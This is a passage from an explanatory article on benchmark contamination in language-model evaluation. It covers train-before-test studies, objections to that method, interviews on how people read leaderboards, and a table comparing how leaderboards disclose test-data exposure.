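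An inflation of 8 points is therefore plausible if A's developer fine-tuned it on test questions, but much less likely if its huge pre-training corpus merely contained a few copies of the test. Readers can't tell which happened from a label that gives only the share of exposed datasets. Testing the model may distinguish leakage from in-domain training. *CleanScore* (2026), a paper on auditing models from their answers alone, reports a contamination measure of 0.187 for leakage of the test set and −0.012 for models trained only on the official training split. But in-domain training may still have changed a model's score even if this measure is near zero.

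### Equal preparation instead of policing

In *Training on the Test Task*, the first version of their paper on equal fine-tuning, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue that evaluators should ignore labels and prepare every model equally instead of trying to prohibit preparation. They say that developers who know how their models will be tested will inevitably prepare for those tests, that outsiders can't reliably detect the preparation, and that developers will keep finding new ways to do it.

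They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, but the organisers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up.

The researchers tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal pre-training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. This almost eliminated the newer models' advantage. Models moved an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking, and the largest moves were 16 and 21 places.

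Newer models might have differed from older ones in other ways, so the researchers also fine-tuned some of the older models and compared them with the rest. The gap between these two groups was like the one between old and new models, and further fine-tuning of both groups removed it.

Another experiment suggests that the newer models had been trained on a type of question rather than memorised answers. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when the researchers scored models by the probability they assigned to each possible answer. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, newer models had a large lead. Memorising leaked answers should have helped in both formats.

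The 19-point gap on GSM8K is a reason to read labels cautiously. It is more than twice the break-even figure in the example, and part of it may come from training on similar problems from other sources. MTEB's zero-shot score would not show that part.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied the method on a larger scale. It fine-tuned 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using up to 50,000 examples from that benchmark's training data. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. The paper then checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order.

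Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 without the shared preparation to 0.76 with it. If there are no ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 88% of the pairs of models on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

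Benchmarks can agree with each other and still be wrong about which model is best for a particular job. Some agreement is also to be expected because the models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. But both comparisons used the same models, so size alone does not explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues also ranked the base models, before any fine-tuning, by how well they predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have trained on. This ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (0.78), which makes it less likely that the fine-tuning itself created the agreement between benchmarks.

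### Objections to train-before-test

Cost is a problem for a leaderboard with hundreds of models. Zhang and colleagues reply that evaluators would need fewer benchmarks, because a ranking on one would carry over better to others. Fewer benchmarks might be enough for a general ranking, but not for readers who want to know how models perform on a specific task.

Evaluators also cannot fine-tune many commercial models. Zhang and colleagues blame the providers and hope that the method will encourage them to allow fine-tuning. Until they do, a leaderboard would have to leave those models out or list them separately without the shared fine-tuning. Leaving them out could drive readers away, as Enevoldsen feared a strict filter would at MTEB.

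Many newer benchmarks have no training data, and an official training set may not match the test. MMLU's training set, for example, is mostly reading-comprehension questions, while the test covers general knowledge. Wang and Heckel avoid this problem with their reinforcement-learning method, which needs only one labelled example. On MATH500, changing that example altered the result by less than 1%, far less than the variation they found between ordinary training sets.

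Preparing all models the same way may also fail to remove an advantage from leaked test answers. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their contaminated models on MATH's official training split. Models that had seen more than ten copies of the test became worse at predicting it, partly because they forgot some of what they had memorised. Fine-tuning might therefore weaken the effect of a leak, but this experiment used small models and does not show that their scores became comparable with clean models' scores.

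The most important objection is that many people use models without adapting them. These users benefit if a developer has already taught a model to answer questions in the required format, and they gain nothing from a rival that could do as well after more work. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend their method as a complement to ordinary testing, mainly for people who plan to adapt a model.

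In Wang and Heckel's test on hospital cases, base models did poorly at diagnosis when tested directly, but after preparation they were about as accurate as doctors. A hospital that wanted to use a model without further training would need the direct test result, but that same result might lead a hospital willing to train a model to reject a good candidate.

### How people read leaderboards

A label can help readers only if they notice it and know how to use it. No published experiment seems to have tested how people respond to contamination labels or whether they notice when a leaderboard hides models by default. The closest evidence comes from interviews about leaderboards in general.

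For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers. Even technical staff struggled to relate benchmark scores to their own projects. Interviewees said raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the highest-scoring model, even if another might work equally well in practice and suit the city's values better. Such readers would probably choose A in the example, whatever the percentage beside its score.

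The Amsterdam team therefore replaced raw quality scores with ratings from 1 to 5 in its overview of more than 30 models. The overview also has a column showing whether a model's training data is open or at least described. The city's advisers had asked about training data out of concern about privacy law, copyright and how developers collected it. Readers with these concerns could mistake a "100% zero-shot" label for a sign that the data was acceptable, although the label doesn't address any of them.

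Knowing about contamination doesn't necessarily help people interpret a score. Seven of the eight researchers Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed knew that developers could game fixed benchmarks, but participants from outside language research could not say what a score of 68% or 72% on MMLU meant, so they could hardly have judged whether 8 points of inflation was a lot. When asked what leaderboards lacked, seven of the eight wanted information about cost.

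The harm an inflated score does depends on how readers use it. In the interviews by Hardy and colleagues, people in product development and policy generally tested a model further before relying on it. An inflated score might put a weak model on their shortlist, but further testing could reveal the problem. If a default filter hid a good model from them, they would have no chance to test it. Academic researchers more often treated a higher score as sufficient evidence that a method was better, so inflation could mislead them more directly.

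Readers may not realise that a default view is incomplete. Sadeghi and colleagues cite a study of social media by Eslami and colleagues, in which most users did not know that an algorithm selected the posts they saw. Filtering is easier to see on a leaderboard with a visible filter setting, but there seem to be no published figures on how many visitors change it.

Researchers could settle much of this by randomly assigning people to see the same table with no label, a percentage, a coloured warning or a default filter, and asking them to choose a model for a described task. They could compare how well the chosen models performed on data that none of the models had trained on. Sadeghi and colleagues recommend controlled experiments on leaderboard design, though not specifically on contamination labels.

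### The leaderboards compared

None of the leaderboards below reports how many points contamination added to a score. They differ in how precisely they identify a model's exposure to the test data, which determines whether a reader can calculate a break-even point or compare two models on data new to both. The table describes the rules discussed in earlier sections, though the maintainers have since changed some of these rules.

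| Leaderboard | Unit of disclosure | Source of information | Treatment of undisclosed models | Effect on rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Whole model | Users' reports, judged by the maintainers | Ranked normally unless flagged | Flagged models hidden by default; a few removed for good |
| MTEB, January 2025 | Whole model | Developers' declarations | Shown with a warning sign | Any declared exposure hid the model by default |
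| MTEB, later label | Share of the benchmark's datasets | Developers' declarations | Ranked without a percentage | None |
| RTEB, at launch | Average scores on open and private data | Maintainers' own tests | Same as other models | Private scores counted towards the rank |
| GIFT-Eval, 2025 | Whole model: leakage answer and zero-shot tag | Developers' declarations | Models marked N/A listed last | Models with declared leakage listed below all those without |
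| fev-bench | Each task | Developers' declarations | No separate status; no declaration counts as no overlap | Chronos-Bolt's result replaces the model's own |
| LiveCodeBench | Each problem's release date | Public dates and developers' stated training cutoffs | No cutoff for readers to compare with | Depends on the time window the reader chooses |
| MathArena, contests | Each model's result on a contest | Public dates | Same as other models | None |
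| SWE-rebench | Each model's result in a time window | Public dates | Same as other models | None |
| HELM | Each pair of model and test | Published evidence of exposure | No entry, as for models with no known exposure | None |
| EvalPlus | Whole model: whether its training data is open | Public availability of the data | No open-data symbol | None |
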